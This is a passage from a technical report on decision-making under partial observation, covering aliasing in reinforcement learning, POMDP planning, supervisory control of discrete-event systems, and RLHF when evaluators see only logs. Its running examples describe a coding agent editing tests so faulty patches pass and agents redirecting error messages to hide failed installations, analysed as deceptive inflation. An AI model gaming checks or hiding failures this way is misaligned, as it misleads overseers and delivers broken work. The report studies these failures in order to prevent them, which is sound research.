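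The learner used one-step Q-learning, which updates its estimate for an action from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. It moved away from the perfect policy even when it started there. Each step of delay multiplied rewards by 0.8, so the true values of the two merged squares were 2,048 and 4,000. If an agent that always moves right visits each of them once per trial, their shared estimate settles at about 2,690. The estimate for the fifth square, which leads to the sixth, is 80% of that, or about 2,150. From the fourth square, going back to the third therefore looks better than going on to the fifth. But once the agent starts turning back, it rarely reaches the sixth square, so the shared estimate falls and going right looks better again. The learner repeats this cycle without settling, whereas the robot at the two doors learned a wrong policy and kept it.

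Whitehead and Ballard then built a learner that could choose where to look, and tested it on a task with coloured blocks. A simulated robot earned a reward for picking up a green block, which might be under others. The robot could register the details of only two marked blocks at a time. It could see how many blocks were on top of the green one if it directed its attention marker there, but if it looked at a blue block instead, it could not tell whether the green one was clear.

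Before each physical action, the robot shifted its attention four times, which gave it up to five views of the same pile. It then acted on the view with the highest estimated value, which Whitehead and Ballard called the "lion" because it took the lion's share of the credit or blame. If the lion's estimate was too high, the algorithm reset it to zero. A view that merges good and bad states has a value averaged over them, so sooner or later its estimate is too high for the state the robot is in. An unambiguous view can keep its value once the views that follow it on the way to the reward are also unambiguous. The algorithm thus suppressed ambiguous views without direct information about which views were ambiguous.

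Over 200 runs of 1,000 piles each, with four blocks per pile, the robot learned to look at the green block and eventually took about 25% more steps than the minimum, partly because it kept taking random actions to explore. It learned the easy piles first and still failed on about 10% of the hardest, which had three blocks on top of the green one.

The method requires a deterministic world, because otherwise bad luck makes an unambiguous view look unreliable too, and one unlucky event can wipe out a chain of good estimates. Each state must also have at least one view that identifies it well enough. The robot could not distinguish a green block with three blocks on top from one with four or more, so in those cases no choice of where to look would have told it how many to remove. The robot also had no memory, which some tasks require. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who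 hears the bell and must remember it until the next stop, when nothing in view shows that a passenger wants to get off. *Reinforcement learning of non-Markov decision processes* says that a family of methods, including this one, assumes the agent can identify the state from what it senses now, if it directs its senses well.

### Learning what to remember

Chrisman had the agent learn a probabilistic model that keeps track of things out of sight, such as a charger behind the robot. The agent has to discover which distinctions matter from the way its predictions fail. This is flexible but slow. On a simulated spacecraft docking task, where some sensors were wrong 30% of the time and some actions failed up to 70% of the time, the method needed almost 8,000 steps.

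McCallum's Nearest Sequence Memory learned the same task in under 1,000. It stores every action, signal and reward in one sequence. To choose an action, it finds the earlier moments whose preceding events match the latest ones for the most steps, then averages what each action led to at those moments. McCallum tested it in four mazes where the agent sensed only the walls next to it. It learned two of them in about a twentieth of the time his earlier algorithm needed, and it learned the other two, which the earlier algorithm had not solved. It did not always find the best policy. McCallum thought this was mainly because it cannot distinguish differences in history that matter from noise.

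He attributes the speed to keeping the raw record. If an agent instead sorts each experience into its current categories while those categories are still wrong, it assigns the experience to the wrong state and cannot re-sort it later.

An agent that stores its whole history need not use all of it. McCallum, in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, lets the agent split one internal state into two only when that helps it predict future reward. McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, combines this test with the stored record in an algorithm called Utile Suffix Memory, which looks further back only where doing so changes the expected reward. In terms of cells, the agent refines its view only where the task requires a finer distinction.

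In *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors*, Brafman and Shani found that matching histories works less well when the sensors make mistakes. They tested this in two of the mazes McCallum had used, with an agent that had four sensors, one for each neighbouring wall. In the first maze, the agent needed to remember only its last two observations. The table shows its average reward per step in that maze, late in training.

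| Accuracy of each sensor | Q-learning on the last two observations | Utile Suffix Memory | Noise-tolerant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

When each sensor is 85% accurate, all four are right at once only 52% of the time, and two observations in a row are fully right only 27% of the time. The same place then produces many different histories, and an algorithm that looks for exact matches treats them as unrelated. Brafman and Shani's version gives each experience partial weight in all the histories that could have produced it, so the agent can still use what it learned from correct readings when it gets a rare misreading. The gain over Utile Suffix Memory was 85% at the highest noise level in this maze and 23% in the other. But the agent has to know how accurate its sensors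 are, which is again part of the model. Even with that knowledge, the extra noise reduced its reward by almost half.

### Hard plans and wrong models

Updating a belief is easy when there are few states, but planning with beliefs can be extremely hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. With full observation, the same problem has efficient algorithms. Unlimited preparation would probably not help, because even carrying out the best plan step by step is unlikely to be possible with moderate time and memory. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, finding a nearly optimal plan is generally hard too. For several versions of the problem, no efficient algorithm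 can guarantee a result within a fixed factor or amount of the best one, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

Planning is still hard without memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, but also reports that learning methods aimed at total reward often find good memoryless policies.

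These results concern the worst cases. Cassandra and colleagues solved a problem with 23 states, four actions and 11 signals in under half an hour on 1990s computers, and the plan needed only four memory states. Deciding whether to rerun a test once takes a few lines of arithmetic. The difficulty matters in practice when a supervisor has to plan a long series of checks on a system with many parts, and each check affects which later ones are worth making. Ten components that may each be working or broken give 1,024 states.

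A wrong model can do more damage than a mediocre plan. If a rerun in D passes 30% of the time rather than 90%, the probability of D after two failures is 26% rather than 5%. If bad fixes pass reruns by luck more than about 11% of the time, a pass on the first rerun no longer justifies approval. Bayes' rule cannot correct such errors, because it takes these probabilities as given. It also cannot raise a probability from zero, so it cannot help a supervisor who has never considered that the tests might have been edited.

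Learning the model from data is still a research problem. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson et al., 2026) studies an agent that knows which actions and signals exist but must learn the hidden states and both probability tables from experience. Its motivating example is a locking mechanism. The paper contrasts this with predictive state representations, an older approach that learns only what it needs to predict future outcomes. Either approach can distinguish two situations only if they produce different data. Test reports alone would give no basis for separating A from B, since both predict another pass.

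### Reading a whole run

An evaluator who reads an agent's whole run can distinguish two situations that look the same in the closing report, because the run includes the command that changed the test file in B but not in A. A longer record doesn't help without that entry, since a hundred pages of passing tests would leave the odds at six to one. If the agent changed the file through a script whose effects the record omits, the two runs may again look the same.

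Lambrechts measures the information a summary loses as the average distance between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on the summary. For example, the full record of a passing patch might show for certain whether it is A or B, while someone who sees only the pass gives A a probability of 6/7. That probability is off by 1/7 if the patch is A and by 6/7 if it is B, for a probability-weighted average of about 0.24. The measure does not depend on payoffs, so it would be the same if approving an edited test did no harm.

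The measure also appears in a theoretical result about training. In many learning systems, a *critic* estimates how well the agent is doing, and the agent uses the estimates to adjust its policy. Lambrechts compares critics that receive only the agent's summary with critics that also receive the true state. The upper bound on error for the first kind has an extra term for aliasing. Upper bounds do not prove that the better-informed critic always does better, but these support his advice to use all the available information during training, even information the agent will not have later.

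Seeing whole runs also helps an evaluator work out which early step led to a good result. Singh and colleagues describe two early signals that both lead to the same middle signal. A payoff of 2 always follows one of them and never follows the other. A method that values each signal by the one that comes next gives both early signals the same value. A method that waits until the end and averages the total payoff after each early signal gives them different values. Similarly, an evaluator who scores each step of a coding run by how the project looks immediately afterwards may miss an early choice whose effects show up only at the end.

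This works only if the final payoff is the true one. If the evaluator scores complete runs by whether the tests passed, B scores as high as A, and averaging over more runs will confirm the mistake. The evaluator has to check the record for the edit or obtain a result the agent could not alter, such as a run of the original tests on a clean copy of the program.

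## Supervisors of event-driven systems: an exact condition

An evaluator who reads a finished run can detect that the agent edited the tests. A supervisor who acts during the run can also prevent the edit, and then doesn't need to detect it. In the 1980s, control engineers worked out exactly when a supervisor who sees only part of what a machine does can make it meet a specification by preventing events.

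### Seeing events and blocking them

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* surveys the theory that Ramadge and Wonham had started a few years earlier. The theory describes a machine by the order in which events, such as a packet arriving or a tool breaking down, can occur. A *string* is a sequence of events, ε is the string with no events, and *L* is the set of all strings the machine can produce. The basic model leaves out how long events take and how likely they are.

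A supervisor in this theory can only block events, and only the *controllable* ones. For example, it can lock a door but cannot prevent a breakdown. It also sees only some events. When a string of events *s* occurs, the supervisor sees *P*(*s*), which is *s* with the hidden events erased. In this report's terms, the strings are the situations and *P* is the view. The supervisor already remembers every event it has seen, so better memory would not improve this view. Whether it can see an event is separate from whether it can block it. A door may have a lock but no sensor, for example.

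Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the case of full visibility with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The supervisor that leaves them the most freedom lets either animal leave its room, then shuts the other in its own room until the first returns.

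### The theorem

Let the *specification* *K* be the set of strings the designer permits. Two properties of *K* matter.

- *K* is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. In symbols, if *s* is in *K*, σ is an uncontrollable event and *s*σ is in *L*, then *s*σ is in *K*.
- *K* is *observable* if two permitted strings that look alike never require opposite decisions about the same next event. In symbols, if *s* and *s*′ are in *K*, *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′), *s*σ is in *K* and *s*′σ is in *L*, then *s*′σ is in *K*.

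If *K* contains at least one string and every prefix of its strings, a supervisor can make the machine produce exactly the strings in *K* if and only if *K* is both controllable and observable. Lin and Wonham (1988) showed this in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, as did Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues (1988) in *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*.

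Both conditions are necessary. No supervisor can stop an uncontrollable event that leads out of *K*. If two strings look the same to the supervisor but require opposite decisions about σ, it will get one of them wrong.

Controllability and observability are sufficient because they let a supervisor keep the machine within *K* without blocking any permitted string. This supervisor allows a controllable event σ whenever some permitted string matching its observations may continue with σ. Suppose it has kept the machine within *K* up to the string *s*. If *s*σ is permitted, the supervisor allows σ. If σ occurs and is uncontrollable, *s*σ is in *K* by controllability. If σ occurs and is controllable, the supervisor allowed it because some permitted string with the same observations as *s* may continue with σ, so *s*σ is in *K* by observability. The same argument applies at every later event.

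Observability is the earlier condition for choosing an action, applied to each event separately. After a given string, the acceptable decision about an event σ is either to allow it or to block it, and both are acceptable if the machine cannot produce σ at that point. Because there are only two decisions, comparing strings in pairs is enough to check the condition.

Designers often also want the machine to finish its tasks. *K* is then a set of finished tasks, the two conditions apply to the beginnings of its strings, and the supervisor must never leave the machine in a state from which it cannot finish a permitted task. This requires a third condition, that *K* must include any beginning of a permitted task that already counts as a finished task for the machine. According to *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022), designers can drop this condition if the supervisor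 determines which strings count as finished.

### A hidden event

Suppose a machine has a maintenance hatch with a lock but no sensor. Event *u* is the hatch opening, which the supervisor cannot see, and event *a* is the machine starting, which it can. The supervisor can block either event. The hatch cannot open once the machine has started, so *L* = {ε, *u*, *a*, *ua*}. The machine may start only when the hatch is closed, so *K* = {ε, *u*, *a*}.

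This specification is not observable. The supervisor sees nothing in either ε or *u*, so it cannot tell them apart, but *K* permits *a* after ε and forbids it after *u*. So no supervisor can enforce *K* exactly.

Two smaller specifications are observable:

- {ε, *u*} lets the hatch open but never lets the machine start. The decision about *a* is to block it after both ε and *u*.
- {ε, *a*} lets the machine start but keeps the hatch locked. The supervisor allows *a* when it has seen nothing, which is safe because *u* cannot have happened.

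The second supervisor has no better view than the first, but it prevents the situation it could not recognise. Whether a view is good enough therefore depends partly on what the supervisor prevents.

Neither of these can be made more permissive, because adding the missing string to either gives *K* again, so there is no single most permissive safe supervisor. Under full visibility there always is one, because the union of controllable specifications is controllable, so a designer can combine all the safe options. Here the designer has to choose, because the union of {ε, *u*} and {ε, *a*} is not observable. The theory provides no ranking of the two, but a factory that needs the machine to run would lock the hatch. If the hatch had no lock, {ε, *a*} would not be controllable, and the supervisor would have to keep the machine off.

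The supervisor of the coding agent has a similar choice if it cannot see edits to the test file. It can reject every passing patch, or it can make the test file read-only and approve passing patches. Making the file read-only removes situation B without requiring the supervisor to look more closely at the agent's work.

### Normality and relative observability

Engineers usually get around the lack of a best solution by imposing a stricter condition that unions do preserve. The older such condition is *normality*, which requires that every string in *L* that looks like a permitted string is itself permitted. In symbols, *K* = *L* ∩ *P*⁻¹(*P*(*K*)), where *P*⁻¹ collects all the strings that match a given observation. The supervisor can then tell from its view whether the string so far is permitted. This is the earlier condition for judging finished work, and it is stricter than observability,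 just as judging finished work is harder than choosing an action.

If two specifications are normal, meaning that each contains all the lookalikes of its strings, their union is normal too. Every specification therefore has a largest normal part. Schmidt's *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems* gives a formula that finds this part by removing every string that looks like a forbidden one, along with all its continuations.

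Under a normal specification, the supervisor may never block a hidden event. The strings just before and just after a hidden event look the same, so a normal specification that permits the first must also permit the second. If every controllable event is visible, this adds no restriction, since Schmidt shows that normality and observability then coincide. Otherwise, the largest normal part of a specification may be empty even when a workable supervisor exists, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*.

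Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, proposed a condition between the two. They call ordinary observability "myopic" because it compares only strings that the candidate specification permits. {ε, *a*} is observable only because it leaves out *u*, and a union with another specification can bring *u* back. Relative observability draws lookalikes from a larger set of strings *C*, fixed in advance. Whenever *s*σ is in the candidate, the candidate must also contain *s*′σ for every lookalike *s*′ in *C* that σ can follow. Unions preserve this condition because each string *s*σ in a union comes from a member that already contains the required *s*′σ.

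The table shows what each method keeps in the hatch example, with *C* equal to the original specification. Cai and colleagues prove that this choice of *C* keeps the most.

| Rule | Original specification | Largest normal part | Largest relatively observable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine may start only with the hatch closed | {ε, *u*, *a*} | {ε, *u*} | {ε, *u*} |
| The hatch must never open | {ε, *a*} | Nothing | {ε, *a*} |

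Under the first rule, both methods keep the machine off instead of locking the hatch. Relative observability rules out the lock because *u* is in *C*, so *u* counts as a possible explanation of what the supervisor sees even if the lock would prevent it. Under the second rule, *u* is not in *C*, and relative observability yields the supervisor that locks the hatch. Normality yields nothing, because it does not let the supervisor block a hidden event. A designer who wants the machine to run therefore does better with the stricter rule and relative observability than with the looser rule and a request for the most permissive solution.

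### Checking a specification and choosing sensors

A computer can check observability quickly. Schmidt's method runs two copies of the specification alongside one copy of the machine and keeps the visible events in step. It searches for a point where the machine could produce an event that one copy of the specification permits and the other forbids. If the specification has |*Y*| states and the machine has |*X*|, there are about |*Y*|² × |*X*| combinations to search, or a million if each has 100 states.

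Writing out the supervisor can take far longer. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, gives an example in which a hidden event fixes a position *k* and a digit, 0 or 1. The supervisor then sees *n* digits, of which the *k*th is the one fixed at the start. It learns *k* only afterwards, and must then make the last digit match the *k*th. Because *k* could be any position, the supervisor has to remember all *n* digits, which takes at least 2ⁿ states, or over a million for 20 digits. This exponential growth rules out writing the whole plan as a table, but a supervisor can still store the digits it has seen, which takes only 20 bits for 20 digits, and work out each decision when it comes up.

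These results apply when the designer states exactly which strings the machine should produce. Tsitsiklis shows that looser goals are harder. If the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum set of permitted strings, no efficient algorithm can always tell whether a supervisor exists unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. If the only goal is that the machine never get stuck, deciding whether a supervisor exists is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as planning with beliefs.

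If a specification is not observable, the designer can also make more events visible. A sensor on the hatch would separate ε from *u* and make the original specification observable. The result depends on which events the sensors detect. Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* gives an example in which two cars travel along four tracks in a row and must never be on the same one of the first three. The supervisor can hold cars before the first, third and fourth tracks, and it sees them enter the first and the fourth. It keeps the second car waiting until the first has entered the fourth track, which takes only one traffic light. If it could also see cars enter the third track, it could let the second car start when the first enters the third. But if the sensor on the fourth track is moved to the third, there is no solution, because the supervisor cannot tell when the first car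 has left the third track and so can never let the second car enter it.

Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that finding the smallest set of visible events that makes a specification observable is NP-complete. *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) adds that efficient algorithms for finding good approximations most likely do not exist either. It is easier to find a set with no redundant sensor. Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, use a similar criterion, calling a set of sensors optimal if any coarser one would be insufficient. A designer can start with every event visible and hide one at a time, restoring any event whose removal makes the specification unobservable. One pass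 is enough because hiding events never makes an unobservable specification observable, though a smaller set might exist.

Sensors need not stay on all the time. In *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems*, Yin and Lafortune study rules for switching them on and off during operation. Switching sensors off could save battery power or reduce the risk that someone else reads the signals.

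### Several supervisors with partial views

Cieslak and colleagues also considered systems with several supervisors, each of which observes some events and can block some. If any one of them can veto an event, the specification must be *co-observable*, meaning that whenever an event is forbidden, at least one supervisor that can block it can tell from its own view that the event is forbidden.

Suppose a machine has two hatches and two supervisors. Each supervisor sees a different hatch and can veto a start, but neither can lock the hatches. If the machine may start only when both hatches are closed, the supervisors can enforce the rule by each vetoing the start when its own hatch is open. If the machine may start unless both hatches are open, vetoes can't enforce the rule, because a supervisor that sees its own hatch open doesn't know whether the other is open too, and so can't tell whether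 to veto.

The result reverses if the machine starts when at least one supervisor agrees. Having each supervisor agree when its own hatch is closed then enforces the second specification but not the first. Someone who saw both hatches could enforce either, so what a group can enforce depends on how it combines its members' decisions as well as on what they see.

Letting the supervisors communicate creates new difficulties if messages take time to arrive. According to Wonham and colleagues, the general problem with communication delays is undecidable, so no algorithm can always tell whether suitable supervisors exist. For supervisors that don't communicate, Rudie and Willems (1993) found much the same pattern as for a single supervisor. An efficient test exists for a special type of problem but not in general, and no efficient algorithm can produce the supervisors.

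### Known machines and fixed specifications

The theorem covers only events included in the model. Suppose the model assumes that editing the tests is the only way to get an undeserved pass, so the supervisor makes the test file read-only and approves every passing patch. The proof is valid for that model, but the agents in Ghosh's study got undeserved passes by writing special cases into their own code. Nobody can list in advance every way a program might be wrong, so nobody can build a complete model of a coding agent. The theorem is more useful for the controls around the agent, such as file permissions, network access and the step that merges a patch, where the events are few and the designer decides which ones the supervisor can see.

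Even complete models can be too large to use. Ten machines with five states each have nearly 10 million joint states. Wonham and colleagues reported in 2018 that realistic industrial applications were still few, mainly because suitable software was lacking. They cited such applications for a canal lock in the Netherlands and for the patient support system of an MRI scanner, whose model had more than 6 billion states.

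The theorem also treats a one-in-a-million event like any other possible event, as the maximin rule does. *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Deng, Yang and Qiu, 2018) extends the theorem to machines whose events have known probabilities and to supervisors that choose at random which events to block. Versions of the two conditions are again necessary and sufficient, and a computer can still check them efficiently.

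The theorem does not apply to other goals that don't concern which strings the machine produces. For example, a supervisor may have to prevent an intruder from working out that the machine is in a secret state. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, report that the general problem has been open for almost 20 years when the intruder knows the supervisor's policy in advance. Each change to the policy also changes what the intruder can infer. Their paper solves a version in which the intruder learns only the decisions the supervisor has already issued.

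A supervisor that can force events needs a different condition. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) gives one for supervisors that can force events but cannot block them. For example, forcing an emergency shutdown prevents whatever else might have happened next. The supervisor names a set of events to force. If any of them can occur, one of them does, and otherwise the machine continues freely. The table, modelled on an example in the paper, shows three histories that look the same to the supervisor, which can force *f*₁ and *f*₂ but not *e*₁ or *e*₂.

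| History | Events that could come next | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *f*₁, *f*₂ | None |
| 2 | *f*₁, *e*₁ | *e*₁ |
| 3 | *f*₂, *e*₂ | None |

To prevent *e*₁ in history 2, the supervisor has to force *f*₁. If it names only *f*₁, it rules out the permitted event *f*₂ in history 1. If it names both, it rules out the permitted event *e*₂ in history 3. For any two of the histories, some decision works for both, but no decision works for all three, just as no single remedy worked for the three faults behind one warning light. Tong and Cai's condition therefore requires one set of forced events that works for every history matching the observation. Neither unions nor intersections preserve this condition, so there may again be several safe supervisors with none more permissive than the rest.

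## Training an agent on feedback from a partial view

In the four-situation example, the agent's behaviour has so far been fixed, but training on the supervisor's verdicts can change it. An agent rewarded for each approval will tend to repeat whatever wins approval, and the supervisor decides whether to approve based on the test report.

Suppose the agent learns to edit the tests whenever its patch is faulty. Every patch that would have been in C (a bad fix with a failing report) is then in B (edited tests with a passing report), so the probability of B rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the probability of C falls to zero. The table gives the supervisor's average payoff per patch.

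| Supervisor's rule | Original agent | Agent that edits the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve passes, reject fails | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Reject passes, approve fails | −0.70 | 0.10 |

A supervisor who keeps the old rule now loses 0.60 per patch, although the agent writes as many correct patches as before. The reports give no reason to worry, since the pass rate has risen from 70% to 90%. However, only two thirds of passing patches are now correct, below the 80% threshold for approval, while every failing patch is a correct one that ran into a server problem. A supervisor who knows about the new behaviour can therefore still earn 0.10 by reversing the rule and approving only failing patches.

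The reversed rule would soon stop working if training continued, because the agent could win approval by making its tests fail. Once every patch comes with the same report, the supervisor learns nothing from it and does best to reject every patch.

### Learning from what the evaluator believes

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward function that would explain their choices, and the language model then learns to maximize that reward. Earlier theory assumed that these people saw everything relevant, and Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when they see only part of it.

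In their model, each run of the agent has a true value, its *return*, which is the total reward of the states it passes through. The evaluator sees only a record of the run, such as a log. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief about which run produced it, and rates the log by the average return under that belief. When the evaluator compares two logs, the probability of preferring the first is

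1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is the first log's rating minus the second's, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the log with the higher rating.

The learning algorithm treats each of the evaluator's choices as a comparison between the runs themselves, even though the evaluator saw only their logs. It therefore learns to give each run the rating of its log. With unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest average rating, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs. This average measures how good the agent's work looks to the evaluator, whereas the developer wanted the policy with the highest average return, written J.

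In the patch example, with the original payoffs and probabilities, a passing report gets a rating of 6/7 − 4/7, or about 0.29, and a failing one gets 1/3 − 8/3, or about −2.33. Editing the tests raises the rating of a faulty patch by 2.62 without improving it.

The model assumes that the agent sees the whole situation and that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. It also assumes that evaluators calculate average returns, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They leave out the further difficulty that an agent may write part of the record itself, as a coding agent does when it reports on its own work. Their analysis also covers direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

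### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

If a log's rating is higher than the true return of the run, the difference is an *overestimation error*. If it is lower, the difference is an *underestimation error*. Each policy has an average of both over its runs. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two faults that a policy can have relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better (a higher J_obs).
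- *Overjustification* means that it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is actually worse (a lower J).

Deceptive inflation requires only that the policy gains from the evaluator's false beliefs, not that it intends to deceive. Overjustification makes the evaluator's picture more accurate, but it can slow the work itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting proving to an advisor how much work got done. The advisor ends up better informed, but the student makes less progress than if they had covered last week's work in 15 minutes and spent the rest of the hour on what to do next.

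The paper's main theorem assumes a noiseless view. Suppose training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, and a truly best policy looks worse. Then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly best one.

The proof is short. For any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the rating minus the return. The same holds for averages, so for any policy

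average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J.

The trained policy looks better to the supervisor than the best policy but is worse, so J_obs − J is larger for it. The supervisor must therefore overestimate the trained policy more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. The first case is deceptive inflation because the trained policy also looks better, and the second is overjustification because it is also worse.

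Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it over the best policy by at least the difference in their true returns.

Lang and colleagues construct one case in which training finds the best policy even though the evaluator overrates its work, and another in which the trained policy is far from the best even though the evaluator underrates its work. The theorem therefore does not imply that a partial view always leads to a bad policy, or that the evaluator's error is a good guide to how bad a policy is.

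Answering the comparisons differently would not always help either. In another of their examples, no pattern of answers makes training single out the best outcome. An agent can aim for outcome a, b or c. Outcome c is the best but looks the same as b, and an agent that aims for c occasionally ends up with a, which looks different. If the evaluator's answers favour the appearance that b and c share, the agent learns to aim for b, because b always has that appearance. If they favour the appearance of a, the agent learns to aim for a.

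### Installing software

Lang and colleagues work through two small examples in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. In the first, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also hide a failure by redirecting the error messages, which subtracts another 1.

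Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failed CUDA installation as to have stopped after the driver.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

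Normal logging has the highest return, but the evaluator gives hiding errors the highest rating. An open failure has a return of −4 and gets a rating of −4. A hidden failure has a return of −5, but its log gets a rating of −2, halfway between −5 and the return of 1 that the agent earns by stopping. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers this log to the error message 88% of the time. The evaluator overestimates the return of each hidden failure by 3, or 1.5 on average. Normal logging causes no overestimation, so hiding errors is deceptive inflation.

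A more suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding gets a better rating than normal logging only if the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/6. But too much suspicion can also lead the agent to make worse choices. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1 but is rated −4.4, while trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5 and is rated accurately. Training therefore produces overjustification, where the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is worse than stopping but shows the evaluator that no errors are hidden.

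When the chance of success is positive but below one third, ordinary training does not produce the right policy here, however suspicious the supervisor is. Hiding errors always looks better to the supervisor than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a better one.

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only failures, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. A verbose setting also records successes, but the evaluator dislikes the long log. Compared with stopping after Python, a success with default logging is worth 5, a success with verbose logging 4, and a failure −1. If half of all attempts succeed, trying to install NumPy with default logging is best, with an average value of 2.

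An evaluator who is 90% sure that a quiet log means success gives stopping an average rating of 4.5 on this scale. Default logging gets only 1.75 because half of its runs show an error, so the agent learns to stop instead of trying. An evaluator who thinks a quiet log has only a 10% chance of meaning success teaches the agent to use the verbose setting. The switch happens when that chance is 30%. The agent doesn't learn to use default logging on either side of the switch, because stopping always produces a quiet log and so gets a better rating than default logging, which produces one only half the time.

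Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training agents with a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched at all but four settings, where the agent chose verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop.

### Training that allows for the evaluator's view

Part of the problem is that the learning algorithm assumes the evaluator saw everything. An algorithm given what the evaluator saw and believed can search for rewards that would lead someone with those beliefs to make those choices. Lang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLHF, giving both the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs. The loss in the table is how far the true average return falls below that of the best plan.

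| Example and chance of success | Belief about a quiet log | Ordinary training | Training that models the view | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors, loses 0.5 | Hides errors, loses 0.5 | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging, loses 3.5 | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Stops, loses 2 | Default logging | Default logging |
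| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Verbose logging, loses 0.5 | Default logging | Default logging |

Training that modelled the evaluator's partial view found the best plan in three of four cases, while ordinary training found it in none. Ten repetitions of each experiment gave the same policies. The problems were tiny, and the algorithm received the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, so the results show that the method can work in principle but give little evidence of how well it would work with real people.

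The method failed in the first case because the feedback contained too little information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent redirected its error messages. The evaluator's ratings therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. If the weights are equal, the true values of 10 and 10 fit the feedback, but so do −10 for a success with normal logging and 30 for one with redirected errors. An agent trained on the second pair would have a strong reason to redirect its errors. The feedback in the second case is ambiguous in the same way, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck.

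### What the feedback leaves open

The general result uses two matrices. The matrix Γ converts the rewards of individual states into the returns of runs. The matrix B contains the evaluator's beliefs and converts the returns of all possible runs into ratings of logs. The *kernel* of B (ker B) is the set of changes to the returns that leave every rating the same. The *image* of Γ (im Γ) is the set of returns that some set of state rewards could produce. If a change belongs to both sets, a change in the reward function could produce it, but no comparison could reveal it.

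Lang and colleagues call this overlap of ker B and im Γ the *ambiguity*. They prove that unlimited feedback from an evaluator with known beliefs determines the return function up to adding a constant and any element of the ambiguity. The constant never changes which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every run, but the ambiguity can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

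In the patch example, if each of the four situations can have any value, the rating of a passing report determines only a weighted average, 6/7 of the value of A plus 1/7 of the value of B. The true values of 1 for a real fix (A) and −4 for edited tests (B) give 2/7, but so do values of 0 and 2. A learner that adopted the second pair would train the agent to edit the tests.

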